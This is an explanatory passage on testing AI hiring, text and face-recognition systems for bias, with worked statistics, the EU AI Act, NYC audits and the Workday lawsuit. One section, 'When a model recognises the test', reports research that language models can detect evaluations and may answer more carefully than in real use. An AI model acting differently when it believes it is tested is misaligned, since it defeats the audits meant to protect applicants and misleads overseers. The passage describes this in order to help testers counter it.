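Once a tester has found a gap, a developer can try to remove it from the training data. One method, reweighing, makes some rows count more than others in training. In Shrishak's example, half the people in a table are women, and 60 percent of everyone in it has a positive label. If sex and label were unrelated, 30 percent of the rows would be women with a positive label. The actual figure is 20 percent, so each of these rows gets a weight of 30 / 20 = 1.5. The same calculation gives the other weights.

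| | Expected share | Actual share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, positive label | 30% | 20% | 1.50 |
| Men, positive label | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Women, negative label | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Men, negative label | 20% | 10% | 2.00 |

Other methods transform the features. For example, a developer could adjust test scores so that a woman who outscored 70 percent of women gets the same new score as a man who outscored 70 percent of men. Shrishak notes that such transformations work only on numerical data. A developer can raise a test score by three points but can't make an equivalent change to a photograph or a letter of recommendation. Transformations can also make a model less accurate, and proxies may preserve the bias.

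Reweighing doesn't change the features, so it can also work for text or images, but every example needs a group and a label. It also assumes that each group should have the same share of positive labels, which may be wrong if the groups really differ in what the label measures.

### When the group column is missing

Most companies don't have a complete record of their applicants' ethnicity, religion or disability. Asking applicants is the best way to find out, because they can describe themselves, but many decline to answer. If people who fear discrimination are less likely to answer, the sample may not represent all applicants.

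One large source of such data in the United States may disappear. For six decades the EEOC used employers' reports on the race and sex of their workers to look for signs of discrimination. It has now voted 2–1 to stop collecting these reports (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Employers can still keep their own records, but regulators will have less information for comparing them.

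Testers sometimes infer race from a person's surname and address. A common American method combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

Suppose 60 percent of people with a certain surname belong to group B and the rest to group A. A person with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 3 in 1,000 members of group B and 1 in 1,000 members of group A. Multiplying the figures gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for group B and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for group A, so the probability that the person belongs to group B is 1.8 / 2.2, or 82 percent. The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. It also works poorly when groups share surnames, as Black and white Americans often do.

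Random errors can shrink a gap enough to change the result of a test. Suppose a bank approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.67. The groups are equally large, and the tester assigns a quarter of each to the wrong one. The measured rates are then 55 and 45 percent, and the ratio is 0.82, so a bank that clearly fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. If a smaller survey shows the error rate e, the tester can correct the gap:

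true gap = measured gap / (1 − 2e)

In this example, 10 / (1 − 0.5) gives the correct gap of 20 points.

But errors in inferring group from address are rarely random. Members of group B who live in mostly group A neighbourhoods may also have higher incomes. Suppose the method assigns everyone in group A correctly but wrongly assigns these people, a quarter of group B, to group A. The bank approves 55 percent of them and 35 percent of the rest of group B. The measured approval rates are then 59 percent for A and 35 percent for B, so the gap appears to be 24 points instead of 20. The correction above would make this estimate even worse. A tester who uses inferred groups therefore needs to know which people are misclassified as well as how many.

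### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

European data protection law prohibits using information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on this list, so European companies can usually test for differences between men and women more easily than for ethnic differences. Inferring ethnicity from surnames probably doesn't avoid the restriction, since the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive attribute can also be protected.

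The original AI Act contained an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a new Article 4a, which entered into force in July. It extends the exception to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, meaning the organisations that use the systems. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model may therefore use sensitive data to test it, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For these newly included organisations, the bias must also be likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. All of them must meet six conditions:

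1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical measures limit the reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
4. No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
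6. Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data.

The fourth condition could make independent audits difficult, because an outside auditor may count as another party. The fifth could conflict with the need to keep testing a system after it changes, although an organisation might be able to collect new data if it can again justify doing so.

Article 4a permits testing but doesn't require the newly included organisations to do any. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their data for bias. That duty starts on 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit-scoring systems, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but providers can already use the exception to prepare.

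### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring tools tested every year by an independent auditor, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains, and to publish a summary of the results. The law covers software that uses methods such as machine learning to score or select candidates, if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The law took effect in January 2023, and the city began enforcing it that July.

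The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. A hypothetical table shows why the combinations matter.

| Selected applicants | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
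| Group A | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 50% |
| Group B | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | |

The ratio is 1.00 both between men and women and between the two ethnic groups. But the tool selects women in group B only two-thirds as often as women in group A, and men in group A only two-thirds as often as men in group B.

The city doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The ratios also don't show whether the tool selects qualified people. A program that picked applicants at random would get ratios close to 1 in a large sample. A tool with equal selection rates could still reject far more of the qualified applicants in one group than in another.

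Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agency responsible has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

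## Testing text

A table of job applicants may have a column for sex or ethnicity. A résumé, email or chat message has none, but a model can still infer a person's group from the text. First names suggest sex and ethnicity, pronouns indicate gender, and dialect can suggest race or region. A year of maternity leave or membership in a society of Black engineers can also be a clue. Testers can run a paired test without data on real applicants by varying these signals in otherwise identical texts.

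Scoring the results can be harder. If the model outputs "yes", "no" or a number, the tester can analyse the outputs like entries in a table. But many products generate free text, such as a summary of a candidate, and the tester then has to decide whether the differences between two texts amount to unequal treatment.

### From job advertisements to prompts

Economists ran such tests on employers long before language models existed. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with almost 5,000 invented résumés and published the results in 2004. They assigned the names at random, so the résumés with White and Black names were equally good on average. Employers called back 9.7 percent of applicants with names such as Emily and Greg, and 6.5 percent of those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher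 Walters reported a similar experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They found a gap of about 2 percentage points in favour of White names.

A tester can submit the same résumé to a language model thousands of times and change only the name. If the model starts each conversation afresh, earlier submissions don't affect its later responses, whereas an employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious.

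### The paired difference and McNemar's test

Suppose a model judges 1,000 résumés, once with a White name and once with a Black name.

| | Black name: yes | Black name: no |
|---|---|---|
| White name: yes | 410 | 70 |
| White name: no | 40 | 480 |

The model says yes to 48 percent of the White names and 45 percent of the Black names. The gap of 3 points comes entirely from the 110 pairs in which the two decisions differ: (70 − 40) / 1,000 = 3 percent. If the model favoured neither group, these pairs would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

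χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts of differing pairs, and the result is 29² / 110 = 7.65. Chance would produce a value at least this high about 0.6 percent of the time. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the data as two separate groups of 1,000, the 3-point gap would look unremarkable, because chance would produce one at least as large about 18 percent of the time.

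If the model gives scores, the tester subtracts one score from the other in each pair and divides the average difference by its standard error. Suppose 100 pairs have an average difference of 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8 / √100 = 0.08, so the average is 2.5 standard errors from zero. A difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 1.4 percent of the time.

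Both tests assume the pairs are independent. If several pairs answer the same job advertisement, the tester can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole advertisements at random and recalculates the gap each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the gap is.

### Fourteen models and a reversal

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, from June 2026, applied this method to 14 language models. It used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and four pairs of invented candidates for each, giving 24,024 Black-White pairs per model. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether a candidate should get a phone interview. The table shows some of the results. A positive gap means the model favoured White or male candidates, and an asterisk marks a gap significant at the 1 percent level.

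| Model | Released | Share of "yes" | Yes only for the White name | Yes only for the Black name | White − Black, points | Men − women, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68* |
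| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names and men. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, although two of these results weren't significant after correction for multiple tests, and four showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women.

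These gaps are much smaller than the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted applicants with Black names about 98 percent as often as those with White names, compared with 67 percent for the employers in their study. But the model rejected so few applicants overall that this small gap in acceptances meant it rejected those with Black names about a quarter more often.

The paper suggests that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then brought models closer to neutrality. The reversal is well supported, although it depends on a single older model. The return to neutrality is doubtful. OpenAI's models fit it, but GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

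A gap near zero also doesn't mean that a model ignores names. With GPT-oss-120b, the two names in a pair led to different decisions in 2,803 cases, or 12 percent, but the differences nearly cancelled out. The audit set the models to always choose the most probable answer and treats their decisions as repeatable. Even with this setting, a model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so some of these differences may have nothing to do with names.

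### Decisions that vary without favouring a group

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, measured this random variation. They had four models summarise 1,073 synthetic résumés under names from eight race and gender groups, which produced nearly a million summaries. In each summary, three sentences described the candidate's experience and the fourth assessed how well it fitted the job. They ran every version twice so they could compare the effect of changing the name with the effect of running the model again.

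The average length and tone hardly depended on the name, but the fourth sentence sometimes changed considerably. To see whether this mattered, the researchers had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, rate each version in 5,000 sets of eight on a scale from 1 to 10. The flip rate is the chance that exactly one of two versions picked at random from a set scores at least 6. If k of the eight versions score at least 6, the flip rate is k(8 − k) / 28. For example, it is 43 percent if six versions do. The table gives the average over all sets.

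| What the judge read | Flip rate, GPT-4o-mini | Flip rate, Gemma | Sets with scores 2 or more points apart, GPT-4o-mini | Same, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.9% | 8.3% |

When the judges read the résumés, average scores differed significantly between groups. When they read only the fourth sentence, that difference almost disappeared, but individual scores varied more. Comparing group averages would reveal little or no bias in this system, even though a candidate could pass under one name and fail under another.

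Much of this variation is arbitrary rather than a response to race or gender. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where a new name changed the fourth sentence unusually strongly, running the same name twice also produced an unusually large change. An employer can therefore find most of these cases without knowing anyone's race or gender, by running each application twice, and have a person review them.

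### Audits that disagree

Most name-swap audits compare one group's names with another's, so they miss any effect that all names share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) had thirteen versions of eight popular chatbots score three résumés from 1 to 100, and included a version of each résumé with the name redacted. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the weakest résumé 8 to 24 points lower with a name than without one, whichever group the name suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the strongest résumé 3 to 6 points higher with a name. The words "Name Redacted" are unusual and may themselves affect the score, so a redacted résumé isn't a neutral standard.

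Webster found no consistent direction across models, jobs and groups. This doesn't contradict the reversal in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, because three résumés are too few to show how a model treats applicants in general.

Webster also checked whether the chatbots could tell suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. Grok 3 gave exactly the same scores with and without names on two of the three résumés, but it barely distinguished between the candidates. For a job in human resources, it gave 92 points to a candidate with experience in the field, 92 to one from a bank's call centre and 89 to a finance manager. GPT-4o gave them 83, 61 and 24. A model can pass a bias test because it scores everyone alike, so testers should include some clearly unsuitable applicants.

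Audits also differ in whether they separate men and women within each racial group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites an audit with over 360,000 résumés in which leading models scored Black men lower and Black women higher. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports one racial gap per model, so it could miss a pattern like this.

The result also depends on what the tester asks. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about people in short biographies. All 19 called people with Black names hireable more often than people with White names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. But 18 of the 19 called people with Black names self-disciplined less often, by 6.0 points. The models agreed closely, but only 116 of the 2,964 individual comparisons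 were significant after correction, and models trained on similar text don't provide independent evidence.

### Dialect as the signal

Sociolinguists study prejudice with the matched guise technique, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted it for language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard English, as well as unrelated tweets in both dialects. The model read a prompt such as "a person who says" followed by the tweet and "tends to be", and the researchers compared the probabilities of the next word:

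association = average of log [P(word after African American English) / P(word after standard English)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 3 percent after a tweet in African American English and 2 percent after its translation, the score for that pair is log 1.5, or about 0.41. A positive average across pairs means the model associates the word more with African American English.

The team tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives most strongly linked to the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that psychologists had recorded since 1933. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives. Training on human feedback improved the models' explicit statements without clearly changing their reaction to the dialect.

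The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 percent of those who wrote in standard English. When defendants were described as murderers, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7 percent of those who wrote in African American English and 22.8 percent of those who wrote in standard English. No court decides like this, so the trials show prejudice in the models but don't predict real sentences. Tests with Appalachian English and with misspelled text make it unlikely that a general bias against nonstandard writing explains the results.

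These models are now old, but Törnberg found a similar pattern in early 2026 with 19 newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how much the rate of yes answers rose or fell when the same text was in African American English.

| Question | Average difference | Models with a difference in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional in tone? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
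| Hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The same models favoured Black names for hiring. Törnberg suggests that developers trained them to avoid the bias that auditors check most often, but not less visible forms. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The hiring result rests on only 15 pairs of texts, to which Törnberg added dialect features from a list. The models may have objected partly to informality. A third version of each text, in casual standard English, could have tested this.

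Comparing texts directly can increase the bias, which matters for recruitment because employers often ask a model to rank candidates. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate Hofmann's paired tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52 percent larger when it saw both versions together than when it rated them separately, but the increase was not consistent in the other Llama models they tried. Training one model to give both versions the same scores narrowed the gap for some traits and widened it for others.

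A much smaller test shows why sample size matters. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), Claude Haiku read 15 pairs of sentences, each with one in African American English and one in standard English, and chose "janitor" or "software engineer" as each writer's job. It chose janitor 14 times for African American English and 8 times for standard English. Given these totals, the pairs whose writers got different jobs must split either 6 to 0 or 7 to 1, with janitor going more often to the African American English writer. An exact McNemar test gives p = 0.03 for the first split and 0.07 for the second, so even this large difference is borderline statistically significant.

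### Questions with a known answer

Question benchmarks avoid the problem of scoring free text by offering fixed answers. The best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues released in 2021. It contains about 58,000 questions on nine characteristics, including age, race and disability. A typical question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to order a taxi by phone, and asks who found the app difficult. The description doesn't include this, so the correct answer is "unknown". Another version adds the missing information, for example that the grandson struggled, but a biased model may still answer "the grandfather".

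For the questions without enough information, the bias score is

score = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1]

Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 900 of 1,000 such questions and gives the stereotyped answer to 70 of the other 100. The score is 0.1 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 0.04. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means every answer follows the stereotype. A model could get a 0 by always answering "unknown", so testers also have to report its accuracy on the questions that do contain the answer.

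BBQ takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat, but its questions have been public for years and may be in a model's training data. Webster also cites research in which models that appeared unbiased on standard benchmarks still made biased decisions.

### Free-text replies and model judges

A chatbot can also treat its own users differently depending on their names. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replaying real requests to ChatGPT and changing only the user's name, which was in the chatbot's stored notes. When asked for simple projects for "ECE", one older model suggested early childhood education projects to a user with a woman's name and electrical and computer engineering projects to one with a man's name.

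People couldn't read millions of private chats, so GPT-4o compared the replies and looked for harmful stereotypes. It found them in about 0.1 percent of cases overall, and in up to about 1 percent for some tasks with older models. Its judgments about gender matched those of human raters more than 90 percent of the time, but agreement on race was lower. A rate of 0.1 percent is small for one user but amounts to many cases across a billion conversations. It also excludes differences that appear only across many pairs of replies, such as a slight tendency to give women simpler explanations.

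A judge model can add bias. The models Törnberg tested rated the same message as angrier and more toxic in African American English, so a similar judge could rate replies as hostile when only the dialect had changed. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models tend to give lower scores to text in this dialect, though Yang's test of ten reward models found no consistent direction. Results also depend on how strict the judge is. In the experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, Gemma's scores differed greatly in 20.6 percent of sets and GPT-4o-mini's in 14.0 percent, although both scored the same sentences, which Gemma had written.

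The tester can check for this by hiding the users' names from the judge and showing it each pair of replies in both orders. If the judge needs group labels to recognise a stereotype, the tester can swap them. Suppose the judge reports a stereotype in 6 percent of pairs with the correct labels and 5 percent with swapped labels. Most of its reports then come from its own tendencies, and only the difference of 1 percentage point is evidence about the chatbot. The tester should also use a second judge from another developer and have people from the affected groups rate a sample.

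### What else a name signals

A name that signals race also signals other things. Webster cites research by the sociologist Michael Gaddis showing that Americans see a Black name as less distinctly Black if highly educated mothers often give it to their children. Distinctively Black names may therefore also suggest a poorer family. Names also signal age, since few people now in their twenties are called Barbara. Some names are rarer or take more tokens than others. Testers can reduce these problems by using many names per group and matching them on popularity, typical birth year, mothers' education and token count. They can also signal the group in another way, such as through a club membership, and check whether the result holds.

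Nghiem and colleagues found that two names from the same racial group generally led to fewer extreme differences than two names from different groups, while the difference in the names' length had no effect. This suggests that the models responded to the group, although names from the same group also shared a surname in this experiment, so less of the text changed. Giving every candidate in a comparison the same neutral surname would remove this confound.

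### How wording changes the result

Kitahara and Yamaguchi, of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, varied the job advertisement instead of the candidate's name. They had six small open models rate, from 1 to 10, how well a job suited candidates whose profiles stated their race or gender.

| Advertisement | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Welcomes underrepresented groups | 7.16 | 8.45 |
| Stresses "cultural fit" and polish | 6.16 | 6.25 |

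The models clearly favoured Black candidates with the first wording, but the scores were nearly equal with the second. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe a penalty for candidates who aren't White, because their scores fell further than White candidates' scores. Even with the second wording, though, these candidates scored at least as high as White ones. In the gender experiment, men scored 0.13 points higher than women when the advertisement used words such as "competitive", and 0.42 points lower when it used words such as "supportive". These results may not carry over to tests in which only a name suggests a candidate's race or gender.

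If a tester uses only one prompt, the result may therefore reflect its wording rather than the model's bias. Testers should write several versions of the instructions and the advertisement in advance, run all of them, and report the range of results as well as the average. Hofmann and colleagues used several prompts for every tweet. Anyone testing a finished product should also include the exact instructions it uses, because a general result may not apply to them.

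### When a model recognises the test

Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones far better than chance. A model might recognise a résumé test by its bare format or by the name Lakisha, which hundreds of papers on discrimination mention. It could then answer more carefully than it would in real use. Showing the model two versions of the same text together makes the purpose of the test especially obvious.

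Testers can make the model less likely to recognize a test by submitting complete, realistic applications through the employer's normal software, with new names and several irrelevant differences between candidates. They can also add less familiar signals, such as dialect. The model may still notice, so the employer should also compare groups of real applicants once the system is running.

### The Workday lawsuit

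Tests of chatbots don't show how commercial hiring software treats real applicants. The leading lawsuit on that question is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023 against a company that sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley says Workday's recommendation tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), he argues that Workday is liable as an agent of the employers, and in July 2024 the court let the claims proceed.

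In May 2025, the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed other applicants to join the age claim. Four plaintiffs over 40 said they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the judge also refused to dismiss claims under California law. The law firm Duane Morris notes that this was not a final ruling on the merits. The plaintiffs are now seeking class actions, which Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, describes as a test of whether AI hiring companies can be held responsible.

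On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject the class actions and to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. To be strong, this argument would need to compare the rejection rates of all applicants, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected everywhere.

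Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data it handed over have no age column. It says two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, so a test of one feature may reveal little about the others. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

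## Testing images

A photograph often shows signs of a person's age, sex and ethnicity, but the file does not record them. Testers can indicate a person's group in text by choosing a name, but with photographs of real people, someone first has to decide which group each person belongs to. Different ways of deciding can give different results.

### Who decides what a face shows

Developers have often taken photographs from the web, where they can't easily ask people how they identify, so they pay annotators to guess. Shrishak describes Diversity in Faces, a collection that IBM built because older collections contained too few kinds of faces. IBM took the pictures from Flickr without the users' consent, and three paid online workers guessed each person's age and gender.

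Annotators may label a transgender woman as a man, or assume that a light-skinned man who identifies as Black is white. Self-reports are better for testing whether members of an ethnic group get worse service. Annotators' labels can be better for explaining an error, because a program that analyses photos also works from appearance alone.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest public tests of face recognition, using photos from visa applications and border crossings. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that the records for these photos include sex and country of birth but not ethnicity. NIST uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, but only for countries with little recent migration from other continents, such as Poland, Nigeria and China. This makes the groups fairly distinct, but the results may not apply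 to people of mixed ancestry.

### Skin tone as a type, a shade or an angle

Many testers use skin tone because it is easier to define than race. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the best-known scale in 1975 to predict how skin reacts to sunlight. It now runs from type I, which always burns, to type VI, which almost never does. A photo doesn't show how skin reacts to sunlight, so annotators have to guess the type. The scale also distinguishes light skin more finely than dark skin. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed an alternative with ten shades, which Google released in 2022. Annotators using it only have to match a face to a colour, though they can still disagree about neighbouring shades.

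Software can also calculate skin tone from the pixels. The individual typology angle (ITA) uses two values from a standard colour system. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

A larger angle means lighter skin. By the usual cutoffs, skin is intermediate from 28 to 41 degrees, tan from 10 to 28 and brown from −30 to 10. The table shows the angles the same person's forehead might have in three photos.

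| Lighting | L* | b* | Angle | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even daylight | 65 | 18 | 40° | Intermediate |
| Warm indoor lamp | 65 | 30 | 27° | Tan |
| Shade | 45 | 18 | −16° | Brown |

If a tester sorts photos by this angle, the darkest group will include badly lit photos of people with lighter skin. A program could do worse on that group because of the lighting. Photographers can prevent this by placing a card with known colours in the picture, or by measuring the skin with an instrument. Even an accurate measurement of skin tone doesn't replace ethnicity, since people from southern India and West Africa can have the same skin tone but different facial features.

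### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), made this kind of testing famous. They tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Existing test collections mostly showed light-skinned people, so they collected photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist determined each person's Fitzpatrick skin type, and Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

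Their design was intersectional, meaning that it examined combinations of characteristics. The table shows how often each program got the gender wrong.

| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Testing Face++ by skin tone alone would have shown a 16.5 percent error rate for darker skin, but not that nearly all of these errors affected women.

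When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions of the systems a year later, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent for Microsoft, 4.1 percent for Face++ and 17 percent for IBM. The test did not establish what caused the errors, because the groups could have differed in hairstyle, clothing and lighting as well as skin tone.

### A benchmark built with consent

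Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Alice Xiang and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, avoids several problems of earlier collections. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants agreed to this use of their pictures, were paid and can withdraw them. They reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, so no one had to guess these details.

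The detailed labels help testers look for gaps in accuracy and their causes. Some programs were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the team traced this partly to the greater variety of hairstyles among those people. The team also found that BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, sometimes gave stereotyped answers that depended on a person's pronouns or ancestry.

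FHIBE is still small for intersectional tests. If a tester divided its participants by two sets of pronouns, five regions and five age bands, the 50 groups would average about 40 people each. People who pose for a research project may also look different from people in security footage.

### Editing one face into two

A paired test can show whether skin tone or hairstyle causes an error. In 2020, Guha Balakrishnan and colleagues generated series of artificial faces that differed in one characteristic at a time, had people check how the faces looked, and used them to test programs that guess gender. The programs' errors had appeared to depend on gender and skin colour in ordinary photos, but in the controlled series they depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair. The unequal service in *Gender Shades* is still real, but this result suggests that adjusting only for skin colour might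 not fix it.

In 2024, Kathleen Fraser and Svetlana Kiritchenko extended the method to models that answer questions about images. They generated sets of everyday scenes meant to differ only in the person's apparent race and gender, and found that the models' answers differed too.

Editing an image is harder to control than changing a name in text. If a tester uses an image generator to turn a man at a desk into a woman, the generator may also make her younger, add a smile or replace the office with a kitchen. Any of these changes could affect the tested model's answer. The tester can limit the edit to the face and hair, then ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to compare age, expression and setting in the two versions.

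As with name changes, the tester also needs a control edit that keeps the person in the same group. Suppose a model rates how professional people look. Changing a person's apparent race shifts the rating by 0.30 points on average, ignoring direction, and swapping in another face of the same apparent race shifts it by 0.27. Most of the 0.30-point shift then comes from using a different face.

### False matches and false non-matches

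Programs that guess gender analyse a single face, while face recognition programs check whether two photos show the same person. They turn each photo into a vector and compute a similarity score, much as search software compares passages. They report a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false match links photos of two different people, and a false non-match fails to link two photos of the same person. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common.

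One threshold can give two groups very different error rates. Suppose each group's scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the average is 0.40 in group A and 0.45 in group B. With a threshold of 0.75, the program falsely matches about 2 in 10,000 pairs in group A and 13 in 10,000 in group B, almost six times as many. Raising group B's threshold to 0.80 would remove the gap, but the system usually can't tell which group the person in a new photo belongs to.

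The two kinds of error tend to have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend heavily on photo quality, which suffers when a camera underexposes dark skin or points at the wrong height for a very tall person. False match rates differ between groups even when the photos are excellent, often because the training images contained too few people from some groups.

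Searching a database multiplies small error rates. In an example from NIST, a database holds photos of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for pairs of women and 1 in 10 million for pairs of men, and the program never confuses a woman with a man. The expected number of false matches per search is

women: 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2
men: 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008

About 18 percent of searches for a woman who isn't in the database will therefore return at least one wrong person, compared with 0.8 percent of such searches for a man, even though the database contains four times as many men.

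### The latest NIST results

In 2019 NIST reported that most face-recognition algorithms had different error rates for different groups. Its December 2025 summary has similar findings, although the leading algorithms have become very accurate and some developers have reduced the gaps. False match rates differ between groups much more than false non-match rates do. False matches are generally more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for very young or old people.

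The gap in false match rates between groups varies greatly by algorithm. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women wrongly returned someone about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. The database contained more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, so there were more chances of a false match. After adjusting for this, the rate for East Asian women was still about 60 times as high. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

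Age can widen the gap. For one algorithm, NIST measured about 1 false match in 16,000 comparisons for Polish men aged 20 to 35, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. NIST advises operators to set the threshold for the group with the most false matches. This reduces false matches for that group, but the program will miss more true matches.

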